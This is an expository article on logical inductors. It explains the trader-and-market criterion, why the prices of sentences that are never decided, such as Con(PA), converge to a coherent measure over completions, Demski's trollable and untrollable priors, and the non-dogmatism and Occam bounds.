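# Logical inductors on sentences that are never decided: settled probabilities, calibration and learning rates

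## Independent sentences, markets in sentences, and what a logical inductor is

A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises them day by day as a separate procedure lists theorems. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues defined logical inductors and constructed the first one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each probability as the price of a share in the sentence and require that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited sum.

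If the procedure eventually lists a sentence as a theorem, a good price for that sentence is close to 1, preferably well before the proof appears. But every consistent and listable set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and a logical inductor prices those too. It is much less clear what would make such a price right or wrong, and the answer depends on the details of the definition.

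### Uncertainty about logical facts

Suppose a computer is about to print a digit, and an onlooker is unsure which digit it will be. If the program copies its input, and the input came from a die that the onlooker did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and only an observation can remove it. If the onlooker has read the whole program and found that it computes the 87,653rd digit of π, but has not done the computation, the uncertainty is logical. The onlooker already has all the information needed, and thinking for longer would be enough to find the digit.

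Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the roll of a die, but not about a digit of π that nobody has calculated, because it assumes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the digit is in fact a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, because an implication with a true conclusion always holds. Anyone who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the negation of φ, so φ must have probability zero. Before any calculation, the sensible probability for φ is about 10 per cent, but the theory doesn't allow it.

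Garrabrant and colleagues trace the difficulty back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. A common repair is to apply the law only after somebody has proved the implication. This removes the contradiction but doesn't answer the original question of which probability to hold in the meantime.

The best-known defence of the probability axioms, the Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, faces a similar difficulty. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the bettor's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. Avoiding every Dutch book is very demanding, because a bookmaker can construct one from a single logical fact that the bettor has not yet worked out. Logical induction relaxes this requirement by considering only betting strategies that an efficient program can produce, and by allowing a finite loss to any one of them.

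### Decided late, or never

Everything below is relative to a *theory* Γ, meaning a consistent set of axioms that a computer program could list, together with everything that follows from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. A sentence is *decidable* if Γ proves or refutes it, however long the proof, and *independent* if Γ does neither.

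The sentence about the 87,653rd digit is decidable, because PA can verify any finite calculation step by step and so either proves or refutes it. The sentence about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is also decidable, but it is decided late, and a direct calculation might be longer than anyone could write down.

Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so "PA is consistent" can be expressed as a sentence about numbers, usually written Con(PA): no number encodes a proof of a contradiction from the axioms of PA. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as formulated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, states that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic has statements in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Con(PA) is an example for PA. By the second theorem, a theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent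 (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel’s theorems*). Independence also requires that PA not disprove Con(PA), which follows from the further, hardly controversial assumption that PA proves no falsehoods about the natural numbers.

Some sentences are independent simply because the axioms don't constrain them. Suppose we add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, each a complete sentence by itself, and add no axioms about them. Γ can neither prove nor refute b₁, since every way of assigning true and false to the new symbols is compatible with the axioms. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses such symbols to represent a stream of bits, with b₁ for "the first bit is a 1". The stream 01101 corresponds to the sentence "not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅".

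Con(PA) and b₁ are both independent, but only Con(PA) has a truth value so far. "True" in arithmetic normally means true in the *standard model*, which consists of just the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true in the standard model because no ordinary number encodes a proof of a contradiction, though PA does not prove it. Nothing about the natural numbers makes b₁ true or false until somebody stipulates what it means. One can therefore ask whether a probability of 0.9 is close to the truth for Con(PA), but not yet for b₁.

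PA can leave open a sentence that is true of the natural numbers because its axioms also describe other structures. By Gödel's completeness theorem, an independent sentence is true in some structures that satisfy all the axioms and false in others. A structure in which Con(PA) is false contains all the ordinary numbers, plus further elements that can't be reached by counting up from zero. One of these non-standard numbers serves as the code of a "proof" of a contradiction. It does not correspond to any proof that a person or a machine could write out, but no theorem of PA rules it out. A *completion* of Γ is a consistent extension of Γ that proves or disproves every sentence of the language. For every independent sentence, Γ has some completions that prove it and others that disprove it.

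Whether a sentence is independent also depends on the theory. Set theory proves Con(PA), and so does PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom. This stronger theory has other independent sentences, including the one stating its own consistency.

Independent sentences are easy to confuse with undecidable problems, partly because mathematicians call both "undecidable". Independence is a relation between one sentence and one theory. An undecidable problem is an infinite family of questions for which no single algorithm gives all the right answers. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

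The two notions are nevertheless connected. If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, because the steps of the run can be written out as a proof. Suppose PA also proved, for each program that runs forever, that it runs forever. Then we could decide whether any given program halts by searching through PA's proofs until we found a proof that it halts or a proof that it doesn't. Turing showed that no method can decide this for every program, so some programs never halt even though PA cannot prove that they never halt. For such a program, the sentence "it halts" is independent of PA and false in the standard model.

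### Theorems, prices and plausible worlds

In the market of Garrabrant and colleagues, every sentence φ has a *price* Pₙ(φ) on each day n = 1, 2, 3, …, a rational number between 0 and 1. The price is the cost in dollars of a share that is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 0.75 plays the role of a probability of 75 per cent. A program must be able to compute every day's prices. Daily prices separate what a reasoner has already worked out from what more computation would reveal. For example, most people can see at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to stop and count when the sum is a long row of ones.

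Theorems come from a *deductive process*, a computable procedure that supplies a finite set of sentences Dₙ on each day n and never withdraws any. In the main example, Dₙ contains all theorems of PA with a proof of at most n characters. The community of mathematicians, with a curated database of machine-checked proofs, would be a less orderly example.

We also need a way to value shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A *world* is any assignment of true or false to all the sentences of the language. It is a *plausible world* on day n if it respects the words "and", "or", "not" and "if", and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. This test treats a sentence that begins with "for every number" or "there is a number" as a single block. A plausible world on an early day may well make the 87,653rd digit of π both a 7 and an 8, because seeing the conflict takes arithmetic, not just the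 logic of "and" and "not". The test is deliberately shallow so that a program can carry it out in finite time for any finite collection of sentences.

As the deductive process lists more theorems, it rules out the absurd worlds. If it eventually lists enough to determine Γ, the worlds that remain plausible on every day are exactly those consistent with Γ. For a theory with the usual rules for quantifiers, these worlds are its completions. A decidable sentence therefore has the same truth value in all plausible worlds from some day onwards, but an independent sentence such as Con(PA) is true in some plausible worlds and false in others on every day.

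### Traders

A *trader* is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n takes the prices of all days up to and including day n and returns a list of orders: so many shares of this sentence to buy, so many of that one to sell. Selling is allowed without owning, so that a trader can bet against a sentence as easily as for it. Suppose that φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and that the orders are to buy 3 shares of φ and sell 2 of ψ. The trade costs 60 cents, and the trader now holds

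−0.60 + 3φ − 2ψ.

This is worth 2.40 dollars in a world where φ is true and ψ is false, and −2.60 dollars in a world where φ is false and ψ is true.

Only *efficiently computable* traders matter for the definition. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Polynomial time is a convenient choice. A stricter limit would give weaker inductors that run faster, and a looser limit would give stronger ones that run more slowly.

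The size of each order must also depend *continuously* on the prices, so that a tiny change in price never makes the order jump. The formal definition guarantees this by building each strategy from prices and rational numbers using only addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by a number close to zero. A typical strategy compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which is logically the same sentence. If one is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of it and sells δ shares of the more expensive one, so its orders shrink smoothly to zero as the prices converge.

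Traders must respond continuously to prices because a sentence can refer to its own price. Arithmetic can describe the computation that produces the prices, so Gödel's methods yield a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price on a given day is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buying a share makes money. At 50 cents or more, χ is false and selling a share makes money. A trader that buys χ at any price below 50 cents and sells at any price from 50 cents up would therefore profit whatever the price. A continuous trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between. Roughly, such a trader cannot reverse its whole position in response to a difference in the hundredth decimal place.

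### Exploitation

Write T₁, T₂, … for the trades that a trader makes on successive days. Its holdings on day n are the sum T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ, and each plausible world W of that day puts a value on them:

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ).

The trader *exploits* the prices if the set of these values, taken over all days n and all worlds W plausible on day n, is bounded below but not above. This means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed amount in any world plausible at the time, while its possible gains have no limit. The lower bound excludes strategies that look profitable only because they stake ever larger amounts. The gain need not be certain, as long as the valuations in favourable plausible worlds grow without limit.

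In the simplest case, the price of a provable sentence such as "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share each day. Until the deductive process lists the sentence on some day t, the shares may all be worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader is at worst down 50 cents for each day that has passed. From day t onwards, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world. The trader is then ahead by n/2 dollars on day n and has never risked more than about t/2 dollars, so it exploits the prices.

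The prices of independent sentences can't be arbitrary, even though no proof ever settles those sentences. In an ordinary prediction market, a share in a question that nobody ever resolves would be close to worthless, since it never pays. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of why this market is different. Let φ and ψ be two sentences such that Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Suppose that φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30 cents, and that a trader buys 10 shares of each, for 5 dollars in total. Once the deductive process has listed "φ or ψ", every remaining plausible world makes at least one of the two sentences true. The shares are therefore worth at least 10 dollars in every such world (20 if both sentences are true), and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even without a proof of which sentence is true.

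If the prices stay where they are, the trader can repeat the purchase every day. Before "φ or ψ" appears, both sentences are false in the worst plausible world, and the trader loses 5 dollars there on each day's purchase, but this lasts only finitely many days. Afterwards, in every plausible world, the trader is up at least 5 dollars for every day on which it has traded, and the total grows without limit. This is exploitation, so no logical inductor can leave those two prices at 20 and 30 cents indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to Con(PA) and its negation. Exactly one of them is true in every plausible world from the first day, without the need for any theorem, so a trader could also exploit a total price of 50 cents for the pair.

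The example works because exploitation depends on the values that plausible worlds assign, not on money changing hands. The paper acknowledges that the picture of a market maker who pays out a dollar when a theorem appears is incomplete on this point.

Suppose, however, that the price of Con(PA) stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day because PA is consistent. The trader's profits grow without bound in the plausible worlds where Con(PA) is true. But there are always plausible worlds where it is false, and in those the trader loses 50 cents a day, with no limit on its total losses. So the trader does not exploit the prices, even though Con(PA) is true in the standard model. Exploitation is defined in terms of the theorems of Γ and propositional logic, not the standard model, so a trader earns nothing for being right about the natural numbers beyond what those theorems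 can confirm.

### The criterion, and a process that meets it

A computable sequence of prices satisfies the *logical induction criterion* relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. Such a sequence is called a *logical inductor*, and it is a logical inductor over Γ if the deductive process determines Γ in the way described above.

A trader may win a million dollars from a logical inductor as long as its total winnings are bounded, so the prices on any particular day can be arbitrarily wrong. The criterion forbids only mistakes that some efficient strategy can exploit for unlimited profit at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from this condition. For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit, and the prices of sentences that Γ eventually decides are, in a certain sense, well calibrated.

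The main theorem of the 2016 paper is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The criterion would be of little use if no computable prices met it, and it is not obvious that any do, because the prices have to withstand infinitely many traders at once, including traders whose orders on a given day depend on that day's prices.

The proof builds a logical inductor, called LIA, from three routines. The first, MarketMaker, sets prices against a single trader. Starting from any set of prices, it raises the price of whatever the trader would buy at those prices and lowers the price of whatever the trader would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 dollar and sells only at 0, so it cannot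 gain in any world. A brute-force search finds rational prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, and so at most 1 dollar over all days. The second routine, Budgeter, scales down a trader's orders so that its losses never exceed a chosen budget in any plausible world. The third, TradingFirm, runs through a list of all efficiently computable traders, admits the kth on day k, runs it with every whole-number budget b, and adds up the resulting orders with weights 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights the traders' combined losses cannot exceed 2 dollars, so if one of them exploited the prices, the firm would too. LIA uses MarketMaker to set each day's prices against TradingFirm. The firm therefore never gains more than 1 dollar, so no trader on the list exploits the prices.

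LIA is far too slow to run in practice, and its exact prices depend on incidental choices, such as the order in which TradingFirm lists the traders. A different order may well give a different logical inductor. The general theorems do not depend on these choices, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove them for any prices that satisfy the criterion.

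## Why the price of a sentence settles even if it is never decided

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any logical inductor and any sentence φ, the prices P₁(φ), P₂(φ), P₃(φ), … approach a limit P∞(φ), the *settled price* of φ. The proof does not depend on whether φ is decidable. If φ is decidable, a proof or refutation eventually turns up and the price can move to 1 or 0. PA will never prove or refute Con(PA), but the price of Con(PA) still converges, even if new theorems make the sentence look more or less likely along the way.

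### Buying low and selling high

Suppose that the price of Con(PA) never settles. Because the price stays between $0 and $1 but has no limit, there must be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that it is below the lower one on infinitely many days and above the higher one on infinitely many days. A trader buys one share when the price is below 40 cents, sells it when the price is next above 60 cents, and repeats.

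The trader makes at least 20 cents each round. After 50 rounds it has at least 10 dollars in cash and no shares, so its wealth doesn't depend on whether Con(PA) is true. It risks money only between a purchase and the next sale, when it can lose at most the 40 cents it just paid. Its net worth therefore never falls below −40 cents and grows without limit in every world. This means the trader exploits the market, so no logical inductor can have such prices.

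This trader profits from the market's later prices and never needs a proof that it was right, unlike the trader that kept buying Con(PA) at 50 cents and never sold.

The argument doesn't require knowing in advance which two levels the price would cross, because for every pair of rational levels there is a trader with that pair written into its program. The logical induction criterion rules out exploitation by any of these traders, so the price can cross each gap only finitely many times and therefore converges. It may keep moving by smaller and smaller amounts, and the argument doesn't show when it will cross any particular gap for the last time.

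The full proof has to fix two defects in this sketch. The first is that the trader's orders jump from nothing to a whole share as the price passes 40 cents, but a trader's orders must, by definition, depend continuously on prices. In the corrected version, the trader starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents, buys half of its allowance at 42.5 cents, and buys all of it at 40 cents or less. It sells in the same gradual way between 55 and 60 cents.

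The other defect is that the trader can risk too much. Once orders can be partial and the price can stay low for many days, it might buy 10 shares before the next rise, 100 before the one after that, and then 1,000. It would profit on every batch, but its possible losses in worlds where the sentence is false would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by having the trader track its holdings. It can buy at most one share minus what it already owns, and it can't sell more than it owns, so it always holds between zero and one share.

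With these limits, the trader buys only at prices below 45 cents and sells only at prices above 55 cents. Its cash is therefore always at least 5 cents for each share bought or sold so far, minus 50 cents. If the price crosses the gap forever, the trader's holdings keep swinging between zero and one share, so the total volume of trade is infinite and the cash grows without limit. The trader is also efficiently computable, since its strategy for day n is the same few equations written out n times.

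### Settled prices as probabilities over completions

Convergence gives each sentence a settled price, but it doesn't tell us whether the settled prices of different sentences make sense together. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do. They use a result that Haim Gaifman published in 1964, according to which the settled prices define a consistent set of probabilities if three conditions hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

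- If Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1.
- If Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

A trader could exploit prices that broke any of these conditions. If Γ proves φ but the price of φ settles at 90 cents, a trader can profit by buying one share a day, as it could when the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents. If Γ refutes φ and the price settles at 10 cents, the trader can profit by selling one share a day.

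For the condition on sums, suppose that φ settles at 30 cents and ψ at 20, but "φ or ψ" settles at 60. Each day a trader sells a share of "φ or ψ" for about 60 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for about 50 cents in total. Once the listed theorems exclude the case where both are true, the two shares bought are together worth the same as the share sold, which is a dollar if either sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The trader therefore keeps about 10 cents a day, whichever world is the actual one. If "φ or ψ" settled below 50 cents, the opposite trades would profit in the same way.

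Each of these traders has to wait until the prices are close to their limits and the relevant theorem is available. The right starting day is a fixed number, and one of the possible programs contains it as a constant, so the trader doesn't have to work it out. Without the convergence theorem, there might be no day after which the mispricing was permanent.

For a theory with the usual rules for quantifiers, the three conditions make P∞ a probability measure over the completions of Γ. The measure spreads a total weight of 1 over the completions, and the settled price of φ is the weight of those in which φ is true. There are infinitely many completions and a single one may have no weight, so the measure assigns weights to sets of them. A decidable sentence is true in all completions or in none, so its settled price is 1 or 0. The settled price of an independent sentence depends on how the weight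 is divided.

For example, let A be Con(PA), and let B be the sentence stating that PA remains consistent when we add A to it as an axiom. PA proves that B implies A, because a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the larger theory. PA does not prove that A implies B, since PA with A added would then prove its own consistency. Both sentences are independent of PA (given, once again, that the axioms involved prove no falsehoods about the natural numbers). The completions of PA therefore fall into three groups, and the weights in the last column are invented:

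| Completions of PA | A | B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| both sentences hold | true | true | 0.6 |
| only A holds | true | false | 0.1 |
| neither holds | false | false | 0.3 |

A settles at a price of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and B at 0.6. No completion makes B true and A false, so B can't settle at a higher price than A, whatever the weights are.

Suppose the prices were the other way round, with A at 60 cents and B at 70. A trader could then buy a share of A and sell a share of B every day, taking in 10 cents each time. Once the deductive process has listed "B implies A", the holdings A − B are worth 1 dollar in plausible worlds where only A is true and nothing in the others, so the trader is at least 10 cents ahead for each day's trade. Its possible losses before that day are limited, and its profit doesn't depend on either A or B ever being proved.

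Abram Demski published a computable algorithm with a coherent limit in 2012, before logical inductors were introduced. Garrabrant and colleagues mention his algorithm, and they see the main advantage of their own approach as how early its probabilities become reasonable, not the limit itself.

### Reasoners whose beliefs never settle

Some sensible ways of learning from proofs do not guarantee that probabilities converge. The textbook method starts with a fixed probability distribution over sentences, called a *prior*, and conditions it on each theorem as it appears. Conditioning on a theorem means discarding every possibility in which the theorem is false and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that a "troll" who presents only correct proofs, but chooses their order, can keep the probabilities of a reasoner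 who uses this method moving up and down forever.

The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior is computable, respects propositional logic and gives every theorem of PA a probability above zero. For any sentence x with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll first needs a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ ½, meaning that the reasoner considers t no more likely than not if x is true.

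There must be such a theorem. Otherwise every theorem of PA would have a probability above ½ given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have a probability below ½, since its negation is a theorem. We could then tell theorems from refutable sentences by computing this probability and comparing it with ½. But the two sets are *recursively inseparable*, which means that no program that always halts can answer "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence, even if it may give any answer for the independent ones.

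The troll now proves "x implies t". This is a theorem because t is one, and it has no real bearing on x. Suppose x has a probability of 50 per cent and P(t | x) is exactly ½. The prior gives 25 per cent to "x and t", 25 per cent to "x and not t", and 50 per cent to "not x". The new theorem rules out only "x and not t". After rescaling, the probability of x is 25/75, or one third, so its odds have dropped from 1:1 to 1:2. Nine more theorems of the same kind bring the odds down to at most 1:1024, a probability below 0.1 per cent.

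The troll pushes the probability up again by treating "not x" in the same way. Some independent sentences keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1 no matter how many theorems the reasoner has seen. Otherwise, one could separate theorems from refutable sentences by waiting for each probability to reach 0 or 1. For such a sentence, the troll can push the probability below 1/n and then above 1 − 1/n for n = 2, 3, 4, ..., so the probability never converges.

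Demski compares this with a familiar reaction to the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. The proof relies on the axiom of choice, and people who learn of the theorem may come to doubt the axiom because they had not realised that it had such an unlikely consequence. Doubting the axiom for this reason seems sound enough in a single case, but the troll can always find another consequence that the reasoner has not yet recognised.

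In Demski's own version of the argument, the reasoner conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. This changes which sentences a troll can manipulate, but some sentences still have probabilities that never converge. The troll can also make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about many sentences that PA eventually decides, before the proof is found.

In *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, Demski argues that a reasoner can't protect itself from even a very simple troll by anticipating it, although seeing a theorem it already expected with near certainty would hardly change its mind. This troll goes through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃, … of PA in turn and proves "x implies yₙ" for each. If the reasoner predicted these announcements well enough to keep the probability of x away from zero, its prior would have to give a positive probability to x together with the whole infinite list of implications.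 But x and the list together imply every theorem of PA, so drawing sentences at random from a computable prior would have a positive chance of producing a complete and consistent extension of PA. This is impossible, even for a reasoner with far more computing power than the troll.

A reasoner could also troll itself. Demski's main worry is that the reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to find proofs in a bad order.

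A logical inductor doesn't have this weakness. If a troll's theorems kept moving the price of x below 40 cents and above 60, the trader from the convergence proof would exploit the prices. The convergence theorem covers every computable deductive process, including one that computes LIA's prices each day and chooses the next theorems to upset them. The troll's proofs must therefore have less and less effect on the price of any given sentence.

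A logical inductor can do this because its prices can change from day to day without any new theorem to condition on, whereas a fixed prior changes only by conditioning. Conditioning itself does no harm. *What are Universal Inductors, Again?* explains that a logical inductor over strings of bits becomes a logical inductor over a theory such as PA when the bits stand for sentences and one conditions on those that correspond to proven theorems.

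### An untrollable prior

Sam Eisenstat later found a way to get convergence while keeping the fixed prior, and Demski presents it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The reasoner still updates by Bayes' rule, but it conditions on something more specific than the truth of a theorem.

The construction draws sentences one after another from a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of selection, and rejects any that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the resulting infinite sequence. Demski had already used a prior of this form. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the order in which the reasoner learns things. When φ is the seventh theorem the reasoner learns, it conditions on "the seventh sentence in the sequence is φ", not just on φ.

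After each announcement, the reasoner expects the next sentence to be another draw from μ, consistent with the earlier ones. If nothing so far contradicts x, the chance that x comes next is at least μ(x), however many unlikely consequences of x the troll has already proved. The probability of x therefore can't fall below μ(x), and for the same reason it can't rise above 1 − μ(not x). If μ gives x a chance of 1 in 1,000 and "not x" a chance of 1 in 2,000, the probability of x stays between 0.1 and 99.95 per cent until the announcements decide x.

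The probability could still swing forever within these bounds, so convergence needs a further argument. Let Φ be a finite set of sentences, including x, that carries nearly all the weight of μ. If sentences outside Φ have a total weight of 1 in 100,000, and x has a weight of 1 in 1,000, then the chance of drawing an outside sentence before x is below 1 per cent. The sentences in Φ have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so after some day the announcements exclude no more of them. A later theorem may still connect x to a sentence outside Φ, but x or "not x" will almost certainly be drawn before any such sentence, so the connection hardly changes the probability of x. We can make the remaining movement as small as we like by choosing a larger Φ.

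This argument works for any order of announcements, including one that a troll chose. It also shows that the limit depends only on which sentences the reasoner eventually hears, not on their order. The convergence theorem for logical inductors does not guarantee this. If the reasoner eventually hears all the theorems of Γ, the limit is a probability distribution over the completions of Γ, as it is for a logical inductor.

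The prior achieves this with a false model of where its information comes from. It treats every theorem as a random draw from μ, even after a thousand proofs from an obvious troll. It also assumes that the truth value of each sentence will eventually be announced, which never happens for an independent sentence if only theorems are announced. The proof of convergence doesn't require either assumption to be correct, but a reasoner that never detects a troll isn't learning very much.

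In the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, Demski's hand-drawn version of the argument, one reader objects that the protection is weak for most sentences. The weights in μ add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above, say, 1 per cent. For all the others, the bounds don't stop a troll from moving the probability between 1 and 99 per cent. According to another reply, the probability of each sentence nevertheless converges. Both points are correct, because the swings must eventually shrink towards zero but may be very large before then.

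A follow-up post, *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, discusses how to adapt Eisenstat's idea to a prior that draws programs instead of single sentences. Each program prints a finite or infinite list of sentences, so the prior can give positive probability to some infinite lists as a whole.

### A settled price need not be a correct one

If the price of Con(PA) converges to 30 cents, the trader that buys low and sells high has no price swings left to exploit. The same would be true at 95 cents. The convergence proof uses only the movement of the price, so it would be the same if the sentence were false in the standard model. A settled price is therefore not evidence for Con(PA), and a steady price of 30 cents does not mean that the sentence has an objective chance of 30 per cent.

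Limit coherence adds more, but for independent sentences it only constrains how the prices relate to each other. In the example above, A and B had settled prices of 0.7 and 0.6. If we change the weights of the three groups of completions from 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the settled prices fall to 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B. All three of Gaifman's conditions still hold, even though both sentences are true in the standard model. The sentences true of the natural numbers form one completion of PA among infinitely many, and coherence does not require the measure to give it extra weight. The logical induction criterion limits these weights somewhat further, mainly by keeping the settled price of every independent sentence away from 0 and 1.

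## How far the criterion fixes the settled price

The settled price of every independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property *non-dogmatism*. They also prove stronger results about simple sentences and about whole theories, but for any single independent sentence the criterion still allows every rational price between 0 and 1.

### Never 0 and never 1

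Suppose that φ is independent and its price falls towards zero. A trader with one dollar buys one share when the price falls below 50 cents, a second when it falls below 25 cents, a third below 12.5 cents, and so on. After ten purchases it has spent less than a dollar and owns ten shares. In a plausible world where φ is true, these shares are worth 10 dollars, so the trader is at least 9 dollars ahead. In a world where φ is false, it has lost less than a dollar.

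After k purchases, the trader is ahead by more than k − 1 dollars in the worlds where φ is true. Such a world exists on every day because Γ does not refute φ. If the price went to zero, k would grow without limit and the trader would exploit the market. The same strategy applied to "not φ" shows that the price of φ can't settle at 1.

The trader that bought Con(PA) every day at 50 cents failed to exploit the market because its possible losses grew as fast as its possible gains. Here, the trader's total stake stays below a dollar because the prices halve. It can trade this way without φ being known to be independent, because it loses less than a dollar if Γ refutes φ.

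This argument gives no minimum price. If the price falls to 0.3 cents and stays there, the trader stops after eight purchases. It can then gain almost 8 dollars, but the criterion allows a trader any finite gain.

Non-dogmatism resembles Cromwell's rule, Dennis Lindley's name for the Bayesian principle that only logically false or logically true statements should get probability 0 or 1. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, discuss a strict version for sentences, in which every sentence true in some model must have a probability above zero. They settle for a weaker version because the strict one is inconsistent with another condition they want, which ties the probability of a general claim to the probabilities of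 longer and longer finite conjunctions.

A logical inductor obeys Cromwell's rule only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues show that setting every price to zero on day 23 still leaves a logical inductor, as does any other change to the prices on finitely many days. If a trader could exploit the altered prices, a copy with those prices written into its program could exploit the original ones. The copy would place the same orders, and its wealth would differ from the first trader's by at most a fixed amount. A zero on one day does no permanent harm because prices can change without Bayesian updating.

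### Simple sentences and the Occam bounds

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on how simple the sentence is. For every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that every sentence φ that Γ does not refute satisfies

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)),

and every sentence φ that Γ does not prove satisfies

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

Here κ(φ) is the *prefix complexity* of φ, the number of bits in the shortest input that makes a fixed universal Turing machine print φ and stop. A universal Turing machine can run any program, and this one reads its input one bit at a time. If the bits come from fair coin flips, the shortest input for φ has probability 2^(−κ(φ)). No complete input is the beginning of another, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all sentences.

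The proof uses these chances as budgets. For each number k, a trader sets aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, and so at most one dollar in total. It buys up to k + 1 shares of φ whenever the price is below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1) dollars. If the price of an unrefuted sentence settles far enough below this level, the trader ends up with k + 1 shares of it and is at least k dollars ahead in some plausible world.

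A gain of k dollars is finite, so no single trader of this kind exploits the market. But if no constant C worked, then for every k, the corresponding trader would eventually find such a sentence. A combined trader could run the trader for k = 4 at half size, the one for k = 16 at a quarter, the one for k = 64 at an eighth, and so on. It would risk at most a dollar in all, and its possible gains would grow without limit, exceeding 1, 3, 7, … dollars.

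No program can compute κ(φ) for every φ, so the trader runs more and more inputs and notes which of them print φ. The shortest such input found so far gives an estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) that may be too low but is never too high, so the trader never overspends.

The sentence "the first million bits are all 0" shows what the bound adds. It is written with the symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, about which Γ has no axioms. If each bit were a fair coin toss, the sentence would have a probability of 2^(−1,000,000). But a short program can print the sentence using a loop. If the shortest such program has 200 bits, the settled price is at least C · 2^(−200), which is tiny but far larger than the coin-toss probability.

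In practice the bounds are weak because nobody knows C. The theorem shows only that such a constant exists, and its value may differ between inductors and depends on the choice of universal machine. For any finite list of independent sentences, any settled prices strictly between 0 and 1 satisfy both bounds once C is small enough, so the bounds allow even a short, natural sentence to have a settled price of one in a trillion. They limit only how fast settled prices can approach 0 or 1 along an infinite family of sentences.

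### Whole theories

A theory may need infinitely many axioms, and a positive price for each axiom doesn't guarantee a positive probability for the whole theory. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Suppose Γ consists of pure logic, in a language with an uninterpreted symbol "∈" that the ZFC axioms would interpret as set membership. Even if each axiom had a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, the first thousand would all hold with a probability of only about 0.004 per cent, and the probability of all the axioms together would be zero.

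*Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be any sequence of sentences that a program can list and that are jointly consistent with Γ. Then there is one ε > 0 such that P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n. If ZFC is consistent and φₙ is the conjunction of its first n axioms, the settled prices of these conjunctions may fall as n grows, but never below ε. The inductor therefore gives positive weight to the completions in which all of ZFC holds.

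The Occam bounds would not have been enough for this. Only finitely many sentences have complexity below any given number, so the complexity of φₙ grows without limit and the bound shrinks to zero.

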